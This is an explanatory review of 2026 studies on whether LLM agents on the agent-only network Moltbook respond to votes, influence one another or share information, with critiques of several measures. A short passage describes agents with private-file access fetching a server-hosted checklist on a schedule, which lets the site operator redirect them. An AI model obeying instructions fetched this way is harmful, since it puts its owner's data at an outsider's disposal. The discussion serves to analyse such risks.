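# Whether AI agents on social networks respond to feedback and pass on information

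## LLM agents, their social networks and what counts as a response

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given piece of text. An LLM agent is a program that uses an LLM to choose actions, such as reading a web page, sending an email or publishing a post, and carries them out through software tools. Since January 2026, large numbers of LLM agents have posted, commented and voted on agent-only networks, which are social platforms meant for agents, with humans as onlookers or owners. The largest, Moltbook, holds millions of posts and comments. Researchers have used them to study whether taking part in a social network changes how agents behave, a question social scientists have long asked about people. An agent might write more of what earns approval, pick up habits from other agents or learn facts from them. It might also post the same things it would have posted alone.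 Studies from 2026 disagree, with some finding almost no response to other agents and others finding a strong response to upvotes.

### What an LLM agent consists of

The model inside an agent is a very large set of numbers, called its weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model on text. They normally stay fixed while people use the model, so processing a thousand Moltbook comments would not change them. Anything an agent seems to remember must therefore reach the model again as text. The text the model receives is called its context, and it consists of standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, and whatever the agent's tools have just fetched.

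Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger that stays on in the background of a user's computer, connects to messaging apps and does errands. An OpenClaw agent's character is stored in text files that its owner can edit. According to OpenClaw's documentation, SOUL.md contains the agent's personality, boundaries and tone, AGENTS.md contains its operating instructions, USER.md describes the owner, and MEMORY.md, if it exists, is the long-term memory. The software copies these files into the context when a new session begins. AGENTS.md also covers how the agent should use its memory, according to OpenClaw's guide *Agent workspace*. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, a manual for running OpenClaw, also describes a folder of daily notes, which the agent distils into MEMORY.md.

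Set-ups differ in how the notes get into the context. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes one in which the software inserts AGENTS.md automatically, while the agent opens its memory file and daily logs itself, following an instruction in AGENTS.md. An agent may fail to open a note, in which case the note has no effect.

### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht built Moltbook largely with a personal AI assistant and launched it on 28 January 2026. It looks and works much like Reddit. In *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe upvotes and downvotes on posts and comments, karma (an account's running total of approval), and topical communities called submolts. A post's net score is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

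The site's count of registered agents grew very fast. Two days after the launch, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, by the developer Willison (2026), reproduced a home page showing 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. Within three weeks the counter showed over 2.8 million agents. Registering an account takes very little effort, though, and far fewer accounts ever wrote anything. Chen and colleagues found 32,644 authors behind the non-spam posts of the first eleven days. A 40-day crawl by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), reported in *Form Without Function*, found 1.3 million posts by about 121,000 authors.

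An agent joins Moltbook when its owner sends it a link to skill.md, a file on Moltbook's server. In OpenClaw, a skill is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that adds an ability. The agent follows this skill's instructions to download a few more files, register an account and send its owner a link for claiming the account. The owner then confirms ownership with a post on X. Willison also quotes an entry from the skill that the agent is meant to add to its list of periodic tasks, so that it keeps returning to Moltbook.

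OpenClaw works through that list at each heartbeat, a scheduled wake-up. Heartbeats come every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of login, according to OpenClaw's documentation. At each one, the software sends the model a short standard prompt to read the task list and follow it strictly. If enough time has passed since the last visit to Moltbook, the agent follows the Moltbook entry by fetching a second checklist, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and carrying it out. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agent then checks the feed and may comment on a post, write one of its own, or both. It also records the time of the visit. The interval between visits was originally four hours or more, but Moltbook cut it to 30 minutes on 5 February.

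The checklist sits on Moltbook's server, so whoever runs the site can change the routine of every agent that fetches it, and such changes have altered behaviour across the platform. Willison immediately saw the danger of agents with access to people's private files taking instructions from a website at regular intervals.

A person who posts on Reddit usually wants something, if only attention. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that a Moltbook agent gets no reward for taking part; the instruction file only contains encouragement such as "be the friend who shows up". Moltbook is also a sideline for the agents, as Chen and colleagues stress that they have other work as personal assistants and coding tools. So there is no particular reason to expect an agent to seek upvotes unless its instructions or training lead it to.

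Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Moltbook in March 2026. Sriram (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* that Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr would join Meta's AI research division, and that Meta did not disclose the price. The site is still running. In June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with a verified human owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026; revised in October) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from roughly 185,000 active agents.

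Chirper.ai, a predecessor of Moltbook, is a network on which preset language models talk to one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compares such platforms and lists Chirper.ai as having about 65,000 agents.

### Feedback response, peer influence and information transmission

People who ask whether agents "listen" to each other may have any of three things in mind.

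A feedback response is a change in an agent's later behaviour caused by approval or disapproval. For example, an agent might alternate between posts about poetry and posts about home automation. The automation posts get thirty upvotes each, the poetry posts get none, and over the next week the agent stops posting about poetry. The agent has responded to feedback if the votes caused this change, rather than something else, such as its owner buying a new thermostat.

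Peer influence is a change in an agent's later behaviour caused by another agent's content. For example, an agent might comment on several posts written in the style of a ship's log and then, because of them, start to date its own posts by the day of the voyage.

Information transmission occurs when a receiver states or uses something new that it got from a message. For example, an agent reads in a comment that a backup program now keeps its settings in a different folder. The next morning, its owner asks where the settings are, and the agent names the new folder.

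Each of these can happen without the others. The agent that gave up poetry could have done so without reading anyone else's posts, since votes come without text. The agent with the ship's log received no votes and learned no fact, though it could always have written one. The agent that knows about the folder may go on posting on the same subjects in the same tone. Its correct answer to the owner is also changed behaviour, so information transmission overlaps with peer influence here, but a researcher who looked only at the subjects and style of its posts would see no change.

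The condition that the receiver "did not already have" the information matters more for LLM agents than for people, because many agents run on the same few models, which developers trained on much the same text. Two agents that both describe consciousness as a hard problem probably did not learn the idea from each other.

A community can also change through selection, as different members join, stay or leave, even if no individual member changes. Chen and colleagues found that comments on Moltbook grew more positive in tone as activity fell, and they suspect that casual participants dropped out first while committed ones remained. Site-wide averages cannot distinguish this from a change of tone in individual agents, so researchers have to follow the same agents over time.

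### Four steps from a vote to a changed action

For a vote or a piece of news to matter, another agent must cast the vote or share the news, it must reach the receiving agent's context, something must store it until a later occasion, and it must change what that agent then does.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that most comments on Moltbook receive no upvotes, so we can't assume that an agent gets feedback. Feedback that is given may also never reach the model's context. An upvote changes a number in Moltbook's database, and the model gets that number only if the agent fetches the post again and Moltbook's reply includes the score. Zerhoudi and colleagues' summary of a heartbeat doesn't include a step for looking up the scores of the agent's own earlier posts. An agent that never fetches its scores cannot respond to them, even if its model would respond to them if it had them. News in another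 agent's post reaches the model more easily because it arrives with the feed.

Keeping can happen by several routes, and they differ a good deal in how long they last.

- The context itself can hold the item. OpenClaw runs heartbeats in the agent's main session by default, so the earlier conversation comes along. That can mean around 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) at every wake-up, which costs money, and owners can choose to start each heartbeat in a fresh session of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens with no history. Main sessions expire as well.
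- The agent can write the item into its stored notes, for example that posts about backups do well, and read the note in a later session. How far Moltbook agents have lasting memory of this kind is in dispute: Li and colleagues list it as a feature of the platform, while Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents have none across sessions.
- An owner who sees the poems fail can edit the persona file. The agent's behaviour then changes because of the votes, but a human did the learning.
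- A developer can retrain the model on Moltbook's posts or scores. This is the only route that changes the weights, and it changes them for every agent on the new version, including agents that have never visited the site.

Even if an item survives, the agent may not use it. OpenClaw's standard heartbeat prompt includes the line "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", which gives an agent little encouragement to build on last week's experience. The agent may also use the item somewhere else. If it reads about the backup folder on Moltbook and applies the tip on its owner's computer, the site's public record will not show it.

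A vote has an effect only if every step succeeds. If each of the four steps succeeded half the time, independently of the others, only one vote in sixteen would affect anything, and a real response would be hard to see in an average over thousands of agents. Because any step can fail, a study that finds no response does not show which one did. The model may not respond to approval, or it may never have received any.

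### How researchers measure a change in what agents write

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of posts to judge whether each agent's writing has shifted, so researchers use a program to turn every post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Li and colleagues used a small, widely available program called Sentence-BERT, in a version that produces 384 numbers per text.

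The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity. For lists u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, 0 that they have no direction in common. Take embeddings of only two numbers, one for cooking and one for software. (The numbers in real embeddings have no such neat labels.) A recipe is then (1, 0) and a programming tip (0, 1), and their similarity is 0. A post about a recipe app might be (0.6, 0.8), which gives 0.6 with the recipe and 0.8 with the programming tip.

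A centroid is the average of a set of embeddings, position by position. It can represent everything an agent wrote in a week, or everything on the site in a day. Two centroids can be identical even when many of the posts behind them differ. Suppose one recipe and one programming tip appear every day. The centroid is (0.5, 0.5) on both Monday and Tuesday, so the similarity between the two days is 1. But the average similarity between a Monday post and a Tuesday post is only 0.5, because half of the pairs have nothing in common. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on Moltbook. After the first days, the daily centroids were almost identical, while individual posts stayed far apart. Thousands of scattered posts a day will produce a steady centroid whether or not the agents respond to one another, so evidence about influence has to come from following particular agents before and after particular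 events.

Embeddings also register some changes much better than others. A change of topic, such as from poetry to thermostats, shows up clearly. But two messages that differ only in a folder name have nearly the same embedding, even if that name is the only new information.

Suppose an agent writes ten posts, then ten more. A researcher computes one centroid for the three early posts with the highest net scores and another for the three with the lowest, and finds that the later posts are 0.02 closer to the high-scoring centroid. An agent's topics drift anyway, so some gap would appear even if votes had no effect. To find out how large a gap to expect, the researcher randomly shuffles the ten scores among the early posts and repeats the calculation many times. (Ten posts allow 4,200 different choices of a top three and a bottom three.) Because the shuffled scores are unrelated to the posts,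 the spread of results, called the permutation baseline, shows what chance alone produces. If 0.02 is larger than 95% of the shuffled results, chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If it falls in the middle of them, the test has found no link between votes and later posts.

Li and colleagues tested feedback in essentially this way. For peer influence, they checked whether an agent's posts moved towards a post it had commented on, and compared this with movement towards random posts from the same day that it had not commented on. Both comparisons allow for drift, but they cannot rule out a response that is too weak for the measure to detect, or one that runs in different directions in different agents and cancels out on average. Even a result well outside the baseline would not prove causation, since an agent might move towards a popular subject because its owner had become interested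 in it.

### The claim that agents interact without influence

Li and colleagues made the boldest statement of the negative view in a study published in February 2026. They define AI socialization as adaptation in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction within an AI-only society, excluding drift the agent would have shown anyway and changes with outside causes. Under this definition, an agent has not been socialized if it changes because its owner rewrote the persona file or because all of Moltbook is discussing the same news event.

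By this standard, they found almost no response. They call the pattern "interaction without influence" because agents ignore the community's feedback and do not react to the agents they interact with. In their view, what an agent writes about seems to be a property of its model or initial prompt. They go further and describe the exchanges as "socially hollow", with agents communicating "without transmitting information or influencing behavior".

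Together, that sentence and the finding on feedback amount to a denial of all three kinds of response, but the evidence is not equally strong for each. Li and colleagues tested feedback and peer influence by comparing the embeddings and word sequences of posts. They ran no test of information transmission in which one agent held a fact that another lacked. They did publish 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts, and only one drew valid references. That result is evidence about whether the community shares a memory of its leading figures, but much weaker evidence about whether one agent can tell another something new. The data also cover a short period for a definition that includes sustained interaction, since they end on 8 February, the site's twelfth day.

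Some researchers doubt that agents yet have a society to be socialized into. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) say a society needs four properties: members with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and sustained, large-scale interaction. They argue that no existing population of agents has all four. If they are right, a lack of socialization on Moltbook may reflect how the platform and its agents were set up in early 2026 more than what LLM agents can do.

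The strongest version of the claim can be tested, though. If it is true, votes should not affect what an agent posts next, commenting on a post should not draw an agent towards it, and a fact that one agent has and another lacks should not pass between them.

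## Measurements of conversation: how superficial the exchanges are

Many early studies of Moltbook measured how deep threads go, whether agents answer each other, and whether comments relate to the posts above them. These studies don't follow an agent before and after an event, so they can't directly measure its response, but they do show how much opportunity agents had to respond.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, asked whether posting on Moltbook is social or an "as-if performance". Holtz used "social" to mean mutual and sustained exchange, in which agents address each other repeatedly and threads continue past the first reply. Activity can also look social when many agents react to one popular post but ignore each other, or when agents post a lot that nobody answers. The data cover Moltbook's first three and a half days and include 6,159 active agents, 13,875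 posts and 115,031 comments.

### Thread depth and reply times

A comment on a post has depth 1, a reply to that comment has depth 2, and so on. Holtz found a mean depth of 1.07, and no thread went deeper than 5. Most posts (94.6%) got at least one comment, but 93.5% of comments got no reply.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found much the same in their 40-day crawl, which included 6.7 million comments, except that by then most posts (59.6%) had no comments at all. Of the 519,297 threads with at least one comment, 85.6% were flat, meaning that every comment replied directly to the post. In 91.4% of these threads, the original poster never commented. Half of the first comments arrived within 55 seconds.

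Comments on Moltbook that don't get a reply quickly rarely get one at all. According to *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), 9.42% get a reply within five minutes and 9.82% within an hour. By the same measures, the study found that Reddit threads from the same period were much deeper and lasted much longer. However, it could match only 813 pairs of similar threads, too few for a firm like-for-like comparison.

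The 85.6% share of flat threads partly reflects how short most threads were. A thread with a single comment has to be flat, and the median thread had only two commenters. Among discussions with 25 to 99 comments, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that only 13.2% were flat and that the median discussion reached depth 3. Larger discussions were wider but hardly any deeper, so long back-and-forth exchanges were still rare. The two studies also used different crawls. Zerhoudi and colleagues' main crawl missed some nested comments, and they went back for the full threads of only 7,243 busy posts, so their share of flat threads is probably somewhat too high.

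They also treat the speed of the first comments as a sign that nobody read the posts, calling it "incompatible with reading and composition". But an LLM can read a post and write a reply within seconds, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. Some accounts are too fast for that. One of the most active performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds and was almost certainly running a script.

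### Reciprocity

Reciprocity is the share of interacting pairs in which each side has addressed the other. Published figures for Moltbook range from 1% to almost 20%, and much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers counted.

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, report the lowest figure. They counted a tie from one agent to another when the first had commented on a post by the second. They left out replies to comments because the downloadable data did not include them. Suppose agent A publishes a post, B comments on it, and A answers the comment. Most people would call that a conversation, but this count includes only one tie, from B to A. The tie would be mutual only if A also commented on one of B's posts. Many agents could not have formed a mutual tie, since 40.8% of the accounts only posted and 32.4% only commented.

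Holtz counted replies to comments as well, and so did Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*. Both found much higher values.

| Study | Data | What makes a tie | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | Comment on a post or on a comment | 19.7% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | Launch to 4 February | Comment on a post or on a comment | 12.9% |
| Price and colleagues | First 12 days | Comment on a post | 1.0% |
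| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | Not specified | 3.3% |

Holtz, and Price and colleagues, give the percentage of ties that are mutual instead of the percentage of pairs. This gives a higher number, because a mutual pair has two ties and a one-sided pair has one. Holtz's network has 63,246 interacting pairs, of which 6,899 are mutual. That is 10.9% of pairs but 19.7% of ties. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that 18,855 of 1,151,825 directed pairs are reciprocal and give this as 3.3%, but the division yields 1.6%. Their percentage is right only if 18,855 is the number of mutual pairs, each with two ties, which is probably what they meant.

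Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with figures for humans from earlier papers, which are 22% on Twitter and 30–60% in other online communities. However, the Twitter figure is for users who follow each other, and following someone back takes one click, which is quite different from answering a comment. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) offers a better comparison because it examined both Moltbook and Reddit. It found mutual exchange substantially more common on Reddit. Agents therefore do seem to reciprocate less than humans, although the size of the difference is uncertain. The paper cautions that the two sites have different histories and that its data come from an early period of Moltbook.

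A few very busy accounts also lower the average reciprocity. In Li, Ma and colleagues' network, one account took part in about 8% of all ties. If an account comments on thousands of agents' posts, thousands of agents would have to reply to keep reciprocity up. Agents with lasting memory have shown high reciprocity in a closed experiment, so low reciprocity is not a fixed trait of LLM agents.

### Whether comments address the post

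Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that comments on Moltbook are "generic outputs triggered by feed position". Part of their evidence is word overlap, which they measured by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The paper reports the overlap between a post and the comments directly below it as 0.69% in one section and 3.2% in another. It describes both measurements in the same way and does not explain why one is almost five times the other.

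Even the higher value would mean little without a baseline. If a post has 100 different words and a comment has 20, five of which also appear in the post, the overlap is 5 out of 115, or 4.3%, even though the comment may be entirely relevant. Using the same measure, Holtz found an average overlap of 4.1% between pairs of distinct messages from across the site. The researchers probably prepared the texts differently in the two papers, for instance in how they handled common words such as "the". Otherwise, the results would imply that comments have less in common with their own posts than with random messages, which is hard to believe.

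*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) supplies the missing baseline, using embeddings. The average cosine similarity was 0.182 for 50,000 comments paired with the posts they answered, compared with 0.117 for 50,000 random pairs. The gap is modest but far too large to be chance, so the comments do tend to share a topic with the post.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' own topic labels are evidence against the claim that comments have no topical connection to the post. The researchers sorted posts and comments into nine subjects. In the three largest (identity, technology and abstract viewpoints), 61–62% of comments had the same label as the post above. Each of these subjects makes up a little over a fifth of the material, so random pairing would produce a match only about a fifth of the time.

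*Interaction Theater* (2026) found that most comments are on topic but generic. A comment such as "Memory really is what makes us who we are" would fit under almost any post about memory. The agents don't simply repeat themselves, though. Of 8,452 agents with at least ten comments, 67.5% wrote comments that differed greatly from one another.

Comments in the same thread also resemble each other more on Moltbook than on Reddit, with an average similarity of 0.321 against 0.225, according to *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026). The study also reports that Moltbook agents often turn a subject into a discussion of AI identity or meaning, which suggests that some of the resemblance comes from tendencies the models share. Agents might also stick to the subject better than people do. The comparison is loose because the Moltbook and Reddit threads were about different posts.

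Zerhoudi and colleagues also studied argument, using a program trained on human debates to label how each comment related to the text it answered. The program found support in 34.2% of cases, rephrasing in 1.3%, conflict in 0.01% and no relation in 64.6%.

The label "no relation" only means that the program found no argument, but Zerhoudi and colleagues take it to mean that the content is unconnected. Suppose a post asks why a backup fails every night and a comment names the setting to change. The comment doesn't support, contradict or rephrase the post, yet it passes on what the other agent needed. Zerhoudi and colleagues do not report the program's results for Reddit, and they say they don't know how well it works on text by agents. The tiny share of conflict means either that agents almost never disagree or that the program almost never detects it when they do.

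### Whether communities keep to their subjects

Zerhoudi and colleagues found little sign that agents adapt their posts to the community they are posting in. They sorted posts into 13 topics and examined the 863 communities, called submolts, with at least ten posts. Only 12 had a clear focus, and the posts in m/chess were about subjects other than chess.

Li, Ma and colleagues found that posts matched the subject of their submolt more closely. In three submolts on trading and cryptocurrency, 66–71% of posts were about economic matters, and in m/philosophy 73% were about consciousness and the identity of agents. But Zerhoudi and colleagues list AI and technology as the most common topic in m/philosophy. Some of this disagreement comes from labeling, since a post on whether an AI can be conscious fits both categories.

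Timing may explain more of it. Li, Ma and colleagues' data end on 4 February, and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* found that content on Moltbook fitted its communities less and less well over time, while on Reddit the fit remained good. The early fit may also have arisen more because agents chose suitable communities for what they were going to write anyway than because communities shaped what they wrote.

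### Lasting influence and shared memory

Li and colleagues asked whether some agents became leaders. For each day, they drew a network with an arrow from every commenter to the agent it addressed, and calculated each agent's PageRank. An agent's PageRank is high if it receives comments from many others, especially high-scoring ones. They then ranked the agents by score, found the largest gap between two adjacent scores, and called every agent above the gap a supernode.

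No day had more than nine supernodes, and the agents in that group changed from day to day. The share of total PageRank held by the top ten fell sharply after the first few days. Li and colleagues conclude that influence on Moltbook is transient.

The gap rule exaggerates the turnover, though. Suppose the four highest scores are 10, 9, 4 and 3 on Monday. The largest gap comes after the second agent, so there are two supernodes. On Tuesday the same four agents score 10, 7, 6 and 5. Now the largest gap comes after the first agent, so the second is no longer a supernode even though it still ranks second.

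Totals over longer periods show more continuity. An agent called eudaemon_0 received the most comments in Li and colleagues' data and has the highest PageRank in the networks of both Price and colleagues and Li, Ma and colleagues. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) found that a core of 0.9% of the 39,924 accounts in a network had a large fraction of all the connections. These results don't refute Li and colleagues, because an agent can have the highest total after a few very good days. But twelve days is too short to settle whether any agent's influence lasts, and "influence" here means attracting comments, which an agent could do without changing what the commenters did next.

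To test shared memory, Li and colleagues posed as a newcomer in 45 posts. A third asked which posts to read, a third which accounts to follow, and a third for an introduction to the community. Each request appeared in three wordings in each of five submolts. Thirty of the posts received no comments. Of the other fifteen, five drew comments that named an account or a post, and the references were valid in only one case. Even in that case, the commenters recommended different things.

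The thirty posts that got no comments are very weak evidence about memory, since most posts on Moltbook get none. That leaves fifteen posts, and the question is hard to answer from a single agent's context, because an agent that has seen a few dozen posts can't know which accounts are influential across the site unless it looks them up.

### Human-like totals, and the weight of spam

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia studied the whole site from its launch to 6 October 2026 and found that much of it resembles human social media. Most posts get little attention, while a few get an enormous amount. As on Twitter, a ten-hour-old post receives new comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post.

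Upvotes were the clearest exception. On Reddit, the average number of upvotes grows roughly in proportion to the number of comments. On Moltbook it grows more slowly:

average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

A post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia don't know what causes this. They tested several explanations, including downvotes, the age of the post and the standing of its author, but none removed the effect.

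The human-like patterns are not evidence that agents listen to each other. Holtz points out that very unequal activity and short chains of connection also appear in many non-social networks. Interest in posts could also fade without any listening, because old posts would receive fewer comments than new ones even if every agent commented on whatever was newest in its feed and then forgot about it.

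Spam makes all the averages harder to interpret. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia excluded from their analysis 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with repetitive comments. These were only 0.8% of posts but held about half of all comments in the crawl. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, just 1.1% of comments are flagged as spam. In Li and colleagues' data, three accounts wrote about a quarter of all comments, and in Holtz's sample, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates. An average over all comments may therefore reflect a few scripts more than the typical agent. Averages over threads or agents are less affected by spam and also show shallow conversation, so spam is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

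### Reading without replying

Even if exchanges on Moltbook are superficial, agents may still learn from them. Someone who finds the fix for a broken printer on Reddit usually closes the tab without leaving a comment. Agents can also learn without replying, since the posts in an agent's feed enter its context either way. Measures of thread depth and reciprocity don't detect this kind of learning.

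Information in comments is less likely to reach the author of the post. The 91.4% figure counts authors who never wrote in their own threads, and some of them may have read the comments without replying. But until about 1 March, Moltbook's checklist had no step for looking at replies to one's own posts, so most authors probably never fetched them. If an agent posted a wrong folder name and another agent corrected it in a comment, the author would most likely have missed the correction, though anyone who opened the thread later could have read both.

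Shallow threads and absent authors are therefore good evidence that the agents who posted got little back, but poor evidence of what other agents learned from reading, which is how most information on a site like this would be expected to spread.

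## Before-and-after studies of votes: whether feedback changes what agents post

Every post on Moltbook has a public score, so researchers can check whether an agent's later posts come to resemble its higher-scoring ones. Two studies from early 2026 tested for a response to votes in different ways and reached opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues found that votes made no difference to what agents wrote next, while Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *MoltNet* that agents "respond strongly to social rewards". Li and colleagues' result is more convincing, although they did not test for several kinds of response. The changes reported in *MoltNet* could all have happened without any response to votes.

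### The Net Progress test

Li and colleagues ordered each agent's posts by time and split them into windows of ten. In each window they picked out the top and bottom 30% by net score, three posts each. They then calculated four centroids: one for the top three posts (c_top), one for the bottom three (c_bot), one for the whole current window (c_curr) and one for the next ten posts (c_next).

The distance between two centroids is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Two differences describe how the agent moved from one window to the next:

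Δtop = dist(c_next, c_top) − dist(c_curr, c_top)

Δbot = dist(c_next, c_bot) − dist(c_curr, c_bot)

A negative Δtop means that the agent moved closer to its successful posts. A positive Δbot means that it moved away from its unsuccessful ones. Net Progress combines the two:

NP = Δbot − Δtop

Suppose an agent writes about birds and chess, and the bird posts get the votes. The current window lies 0.30 from the best posts and 0.28 from the worst. The next ten posts are more often about birds, so they lie 0.24 from the same best posts and 0.31 from the same worst ones. Δtop is −0.06 and Δbot is +0.03, so Net Progress is 0.03 − (−0.06) = 0.09, which means the agent has moved in the direction that the votes rewarded.

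The subtraction removes drift unrelated to votes. If the agent stops posting about both subjects and posts about gardening instead, its distance from the best posts might rise from 0.30 to 0.50 and its distance from the worst posts from 0.28 to 0.48. Both distances increase by 0.20, so Net Progress is zero.

The real values centred on zero and almost completely overlapped with the permutation baseline, which Li and colleagues made by shuffling the ten scores in each window. They got the same result when they repeated the test with short word sequences instead of embeddings. They ran this second test in case agents had copied the phrasing of their successful posts and not the subject.

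The overlap between the real and shuffled distributions is more informative than the average alone. If half the agents shifted toward the kind of posts that earned votes and half shifted away, the average would still be zero, but the real values would spread more widely than the shuffled ones. Li and colleagues did not see this wider spread, so it is unlikely that agents responded strongly but in opposite directions.

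A score of zero means that the balance between an agent's distance from its old successes and its distance from its old failures has not shifted. The paper wrongly says it means that the next posts are equally far from both. An agent also scores zero if its posts were 0.20 from its best posts and 0.30 from its worst, and stay there. This error doesn't affect the comparison with the shuffled scores, on which the conclusion depends.

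### Responses the test could miss

The test needs two full windows, so it excludes agents with fewer than 20 posts. Li and colleagues' data contain 290,251 posts by 38,830 authors, or about 7.5 each, so most agents must have been left out. The remaining agents are the most prolific, and Li and colleagues found elsewhere in the paper that prolific agents changed their subjects least, partly because an average over more posts is steadier. Some of them may also have been simple scripts, which could not have responded to feedback.

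Ties are a bigger problem. In the 40-day crawl by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 53.9% of posts had no upvotes. If each post independently had a 53.9% chance of getting none, about 88% of windows would contain at least four posts without an upvote, and the "bottom three" would be picked arbitrarily from tied posts. In fact, 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes, so many windows probably contain no votes. Such windows add noise centred on zero. If only a fifth of windows had real differences in score, and agents shifted by 0.02 in those, the average shift across all windows would be 0.004.

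Li and colleagues describe the test without explaining how they handled ties. Ties were probably less common in their data, which end on 8 February, because early posts attracted more votes. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) examined 28,683 posts from the site's first weeks and found averages of 6 to 16 upvotes, depending on the type of post. The average over the whole 40-day crawl was 2.4. Li and colleagues also give no average Net Progress and no margin of error, so readers cannot tell how small a response the test rules out.

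Net Progress also measures only one kind of change, a shift from the subjects of low-scoring posts towards those of high-scoring ones. The agent that took up gardening scored zero. If it changed subject because all ten of its earlier posts had scored poorly, it responded to feedback much as a person would, but the test would not detect that. The test would also not detect an agent that posted twice as often after a success or stopped posting after a failure.

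The scores also leave out comments. Li and colleagues conclude that "upvotes and comments" have negligible influence on what agents write, but they ranked posts only by upvotes minus downvotes. A comment such as "this script deleted my notes" is probably more useful feedback than a vote. An agent might well have rewritten the script in response, even if the post's score stayed at zero.

Li and colleagues also had no record of which scores the agents had seen. Moltbook's routine did not lead agents to look up their old scores, so many of these votes may never have reached a model's context. Others may have arrived after the next ten posts were up. The test therefore supports the claim that votes had no visible effect on the subjects busy agents chose in Moltbook's first twelve days. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do if it saw a score.

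### Whether agents post more after a success

Feng and colleagues merged ten public data sets into a record of about 148,000 agents and a million posts up to 28 February. They first looked at how much agents posted, which Net Progress does not measure. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its highest-scoring one. They argue that a share above 0.5 indicates that the agent posted more actively after that success.

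Feng and colleagues plotted this share for about 45,000 agents with positive karma, ranked from most karma to least. The moving average fell from about 60% at the top of the ranking to about 35% at the midpoint, where agents had a karma of 5. Below the midpoint, it varied too much to interpret. They take the decline as a sign that rewards make agents post more, especially popular agents.

However, some slope would appear even if votes had no effect. Suppose the best post is equally likely to be any of an agent's n posts. If it is post number k, then n − k posts follow it. Averaging (n − k)/n over all positions gives

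expected share after the best post = (n − 1)/(2n)

If an agent has three posts, the share that come after its best one is two thirds when the best is first, one third when it is second, and zero when it is last. If each position is equally likely, the average is 33%. The average rises to 45% for ten posts and 49.5% for a hundred. Agents with little karma tend to have few posts, and three or four each would be enough to produce the 35%. Under *MoltNet*'s criterion, that figure would otherwise mean that success made these agents post less.

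The formula never reaches 0.5, so it can't explain the 60%. The reason may be that agents' best posts tend to come early. Posts from the first weeks got several times as many upvotes as later ones, and older posts have also had more time to collect votes. For an agent with hundreds of posts, the expected share is 60% if the best post falls in the first half of its history seven times out of ten.

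Token-minting posts may matter even more. These are short strings of code with which agents claimed units of a digital token, and they make up 57.2% of all posts in *MoltNet*. Agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. If an agent wrote five ordinary posts in the first week, the third being its best, and then published 45 minting posts, 94% of its posts (47 of 50) would come after its best one. Without the minting posts, the share would be 40% (two of five).

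Feng and colleagues identified these posts by their fixed format for another analysis in the same paper, so they could easily have excluded them from the study of rewards, but they don't mention doing so. Li and colleagues' data end the day before the peak, so these posts are much less likely to have distorted their result.

Karma is also a poor measure of the rewards an agent has received. The highest value in *MoltNet* is above 14 million, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues counted about 4 million upvotes on all the posts and comments in their crawl. They also found that the account with the most karma in their data had published four posts, and they conclude that such karma came from outside the normal voting process. When karma comes from votes, agents that post more have more chances to earn it, so a link between karma and later posting could run in either direction.

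### Whether success pulls agents away from their personas

In their second analysis of rewards, Feng and colleagues asked whether success changes what agents write about. They compared each post with the description on the agent's public profile, which they treated as its persona, though it may not match the persona file that the model receives. The analysis covers 9,214 agents with at least three posts and a description of at least 50 characters.

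The average similarity between an agent's posts and its description was 0.345 before the agent's best post and 0.256 after it. Similarity fell for 71.0% of the agents. Feng and colleagues interpret this as drift caused by reward, and add that the agents with the highest-scoring posts were especially likely to drift.

But Feng and colleagues also found drift in an analysis that ignored rewards. For all agents active for at least a week, they tracked the average similarity between an agent's description and everything it had written so far. The average fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. Because this running average includes the first days, the newest posts and comments must have moved further than it suggests. If agents drift steadily anyway, most will be further from their descriptions after any given post, however many votes it got.

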